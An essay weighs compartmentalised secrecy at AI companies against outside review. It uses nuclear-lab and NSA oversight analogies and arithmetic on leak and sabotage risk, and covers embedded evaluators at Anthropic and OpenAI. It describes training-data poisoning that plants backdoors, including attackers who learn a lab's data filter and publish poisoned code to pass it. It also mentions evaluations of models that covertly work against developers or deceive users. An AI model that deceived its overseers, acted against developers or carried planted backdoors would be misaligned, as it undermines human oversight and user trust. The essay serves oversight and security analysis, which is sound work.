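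An attacker may not need to change much training data to compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot definitively rule out deliberate corruption of its training data. If a company lets only five people look at the data, nobody else has a chance to notice 250 strange documents.

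But compartments also reduce the number of people who could plant them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can change the data has a 0.1% chance of trying to sabotage it in a given year, and each other person who can read it has a 2% chance of noticing.

| People who can change the data | People who can read it | Yearly chance of unnoticed sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | The same 50 | 1.8% |
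| 5 | The same 5 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 50, including those 5 | 0.2% |

In this example, a small compartment is safer than a large one because the benefit of fewer potential saboteurs outweighs the loss of witnesses. Separating permission to change the data from permission to read it is safer still. But then 50 people can read something the company may want only five to know, so the best arrangement for preventing sabotage is not the best for preventing leaks.

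The calculation assumes that saboteurs appear at random. If the saboteur is the executive who chooses the compartment's members, shrinking the compartment makes an attempt easier to hide without making it less likely. The chance of escaping notice rises from 37% with 50 readers to 92% with five, and the executive could also choose people who would keep quiet. So compartments protect better against a rogue employee or an intruder than against the people in charge.

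Limits on access can also help against outside attackers. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers who steal engineers' passwords, work out how a company filters its training data, and then publish poisoned code that will pass the filter. Letting fewer accounts see the filter would make this harder. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and records of where all the training data came from. An investigator can use such logs to see who changed what, but they offer little protection if only the small group with access reads them.

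### Whistleblowers and trade secrets

When reviewers lack access, an employee may be the only person able to report a danger. The Information reports that federal rules bar companies from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing, and that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require this protection at AI companies specifically. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Until 2024, OpenAI also required departing employees to promise not to criticize it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned.

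US trade-secret law makes an exception for someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This partly answers the companies' objection, because a report to an official need not reach a competitor. But the exception doesn't cover telling a nonprofit such as METR, and it helps little when a model seems dangerous but nobody has broken a law. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring companies to send California's emergency services office regular reports on the risks of models they use internally.

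Legal protection also cannot help employees report problems they don't know about. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the evidence behind it. An answer of no would be reassuring only if enough employees had seen that evidence and could have recognized a problem.

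## Can compartments be combined with effective review?

A reviewer who can see several compartments may notice a problem that nobody working in just one could, but is also one more person who might leak. The American nuclear weapons laboratories have faced this trade-off for decades. Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises only in the autumn of 2026.

### Rivals who check each other's warheads

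Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of American warheads, compete with each other and review each other's work. Until the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, a laboratory could settle doubts about a design by testing it. After that, the laboratories relied more on computer models, smaller experiments and criticism from colleagues. In their Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, separate teams tackle the same problems with different methods.

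The reviewers hold the necessary clearances and design weapons themselves, so they can work through another team's calculations in detail. The public sees very little of what they write, because the government decides what to declassify. The strictest boundary is therefore the one around the whole community of designers, much like the fence at wartime Los Alamos, which enclosed the scientists who attended Oppenheimer's colloquium.

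A committee of the US National Academies judged these reviews "healthy and robust" in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), but found few that had led to major changes in direction. One of those few improved the laboratories' understanding of how plutonium changes with age. The committee thought the designers usually got things right the first time, and that much of a review's benefit comes before the reviewers arrive. Designers who have to redo and explain their calculations often find their own mistakes, so a count of errors reviewers caught understates what reviews achieve.

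The committee also looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear example. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because without nuclear tests, a flaw that everyone overlooked could stay hidden unless the weapon is used.

The National Academies did find weaknesses in the laboratories' reviews. Panels made up only of insiders can be too close to the work to see subtle faults, and the committee wanted Sandia, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts, to bring in more outsiders. When Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design a proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead, their experts had the clearances to discuss each other's ideas but no chance to criticize them before the government saw the final designs. That made the exercise less useful and left deep resentment.

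AI companies can't easily copy this system. The same government owns both laboratories, so it loses little if Livermore picks up an idea from Los Alamos. OpenAI's engineers may be among the people best qualified to review Anthropic's training code, but Anthropic would be especially reluctant to show it to them because the two companies compete.

### Overseers without their experts

Special access programmes are the Pentagon's most tightly restricted projects. Each admits only people on its own list, who must also hold the usual clearances. Since 1987 the law has required the Defense Department to report on these programmes to the congressional defence committees every year, and to notify the committees before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary of defense can limit this information to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. The department's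 inspector general can also investigate the programmes. The secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. Neither the committees nor the inspector general can declassify what they learn.

The NSA surveillance programme that President George W. Bush authorized in October 2001 is a well-documented example of how such oversight can fail. The White House controlled its access list as tightly as that of a special access programme, though it was not formally one. A few members of Congress were briefed but could not discuss the briefings with their staff. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The NSA's own inspector general did not gain access until about ten months after the programme began.

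Inspectors general from five agencies reported in 2009 that the Justice Department had relied on one lawyer, John Yoo, for its first assessment of whether the NSA's surveillance programme was legal. No colleague gave Yoo's work the usual review. Lawyers who gained access to the programme in 2003 found that his analysis wrongly described part of what the NSA was doing. In March 2004 the department's leaders refused to certify the programme as lawful, and President Bush changed it.

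The senator was briefed but could do little with the information without experts to consult. The new lawyers had both access and expertise, and they found the error within months. The record covers only one programme, which eventually became public, so we can't tell from it how often this kind of oversight works.

### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test a finished AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before its release, and the danger depends partly on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

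Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive details.

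Those removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on it, though some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing them.

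Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic on much of the evidence. That is an improvement if METR is competent and willing to disagree, and there is some evidence that it is. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version of the report and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An outsider who had seen only the public version could not have made that criticism.

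Reviewers can find some errors without such deep access. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A company could let almost anyone check its survey questions without revealing a training method.

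In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues against relying on METR. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Some METR staff also have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR has disclosed, and such ties would disqualify many financial auditors. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, but Anthropic can still end its access, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

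### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
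| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | The first phase concentrates on that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

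OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and to delay publication. It may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions, and it treats this right as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Transluce published the terms of its access in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and review selected tests. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

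The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because the company's most capable model may be an internal one. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users, it could not say so in its public report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so at least one body above the executives can act on them. But if the committee's members lack the expertise to judge the findings, they will have the same difficulty as Senator Rockefeller.

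Critics also object to the rules on assessors talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

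An approved list could protect employees as well as OpenAI. After three safety researchers were dismissed in the autumn, staff have good reason to want written permission before they talk to an assessor. But someone with a serious worry about a manager may not want the company to know about the conversation beforehand. The rule is therefore more likely to help assessors get answers to their questions than find out what else they should have asked.

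Nobody yet knows how many errors these assessors will catch. On 4 December, before the pilots had produced results, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. They made this pledge under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. If that is enough, companies can meet the same pledge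 with access as different as METR's broad access at Anthropic and Transluce's six weeks with selected files.

### What reviewers add to the risk of leaks

The earlier leak arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much reviewers add to the risk of a leak. In that example, the 15 employees who knew the whole training recipe created about a 3% chance each year that all of it would leak. Adding six equally discreet reviewers who also see everything raises that chance to about 4%.

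Whether the added risk of a leak is worth accepting depends on the errors the reviewers catch. Suppose the company has a 10% chance each year of making a serious safety error that its own staff would miss, and the reviewers would catch a third of such errors. They would have about a 3.3% chance each year of preventing one, while adding about 1.2 percentage points to the risk of a leak. The reviewers are worth having unless losing the recipe would be nearly three times as bad as the error. These numbers are illustrative, but a company that refuses review on security grounds is implicitly making assumptions about each of them.

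Reviewers' computers may be a bigger danger than the reviewers themselves. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If a reviewer kept the recipe on its own systems, and those systems had a 2% chance of a break-in each year, the total risk in the example would rise from 4% to 6%. Making reviewers work on company devices, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, avoids much of this added risk.

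METR also works with both companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, then approved what it could disclose. A spy who recruited the right person at METR might learn about several companies at once. Separate METR teams for each company would reduce this risk but would find it harder to notice that two companies were making the same mistake.

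Narrow assignments like OpenAI's have a security advantage. In the earlier example, the recipe is split into five parts, with 60 people knowing each part and nobody knowing all five. Adding six reviewers to each part raises the yearly chance that all five leak only from about one in 54,000 to about one in 34,000. But none of those 30 reviewers could spot a problem that takes facts from two parts to recognize, like the danger at Oak Ridge.

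### Strict rules everywhere, or around a few findings

A company could reduce this conflict by restricting access to less information. METR does not need to know how to break a cipher to judge whether a training run taught a model to hide its intentions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for different levels of protection within one company, such as level 4 for model weights and level 2 for insights. A company could similarly protect dangerous findings more strictly than ordinary research.

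A hypothetical company has 300 researchers in five teams of 60. Ten of them have found a way to break a widely used cipher, and the company limits the method to those ten. Under a broad policy, it also puts each team's research in a strict compartment, and only 15 people can see all five teams' work. Under a narrow policy, it opens the rest of the research to all 300, including what training rewarded, which tests failed and what went wrong.

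The company has also made a training error that someone can recognize only by combining facts from two teams. Suppose each person who can see both facts has a 0.5% chance of noticing the error and, as before, each person who knows a secret has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a year.

| Chance of each outcome | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| The cipher method leaks within a year | 2% | 2% |
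| One team's ordinary research result leaks within a year | 11% | 45% |
| Someone notices the training error | 7% | 78% |

The broad policy doesn't protect the cipher method any better, since only ten people know it in either case. It does better protect commercial secrets, which the company's shareholders may care about. For everyone else, the large difference in the chance of catching the error probably matters more.

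The company could reduce the trade-off by sharing only safety-relevant facts and keeping full training methods within each team. An ordinary method would then leak about as rarely as under the broad policy, and people outside the team could still catch errors that the shared facts reveal. They would miss errors in anything the team had not thought to share, which was the problem with the "question-answer game" Szilard complained about.

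The most serious objection to the narrow policy is that people often cannot recognize a hazard in advance. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that while trying to develop a virus to make mice infertile, they had accidentally made mousepox deadlier, even to many vaccinated mice. Nobody would have put a pest-control project in a strict compartment because they feared that result. In the worked case, an ordinary-looking result that later proves dangerous has a 45% chance of leaking within a year under the narrow policy, against 11% under the broad one. Moving the result into a compartment afterwards would still leave 300 people who already know it.

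But the Australians did recognize the danger after they had the result and before they published it. That suggests checking results before they circulate, instead of trying to predict which projects will produce hazards. If each new result stayed with its team of 60 until specialists reviewed it, and the specialists recognized four out of five hazards, the average yearly chance of a hazardous result leaking would fall from 45% to about 18%. The specialists would need access to every team's results, which would add to the leak risk. Reviewing every result would also delay harmless work, which is why MIRI chose to keep everything private by default instead of judging each result.

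A short wait before new techniques circulate therefore makes sense. The case for waiting is much weaker for reports of training errors and failed tests, which rarely contain a dangerous method and are most useful while someone can still correct the model.
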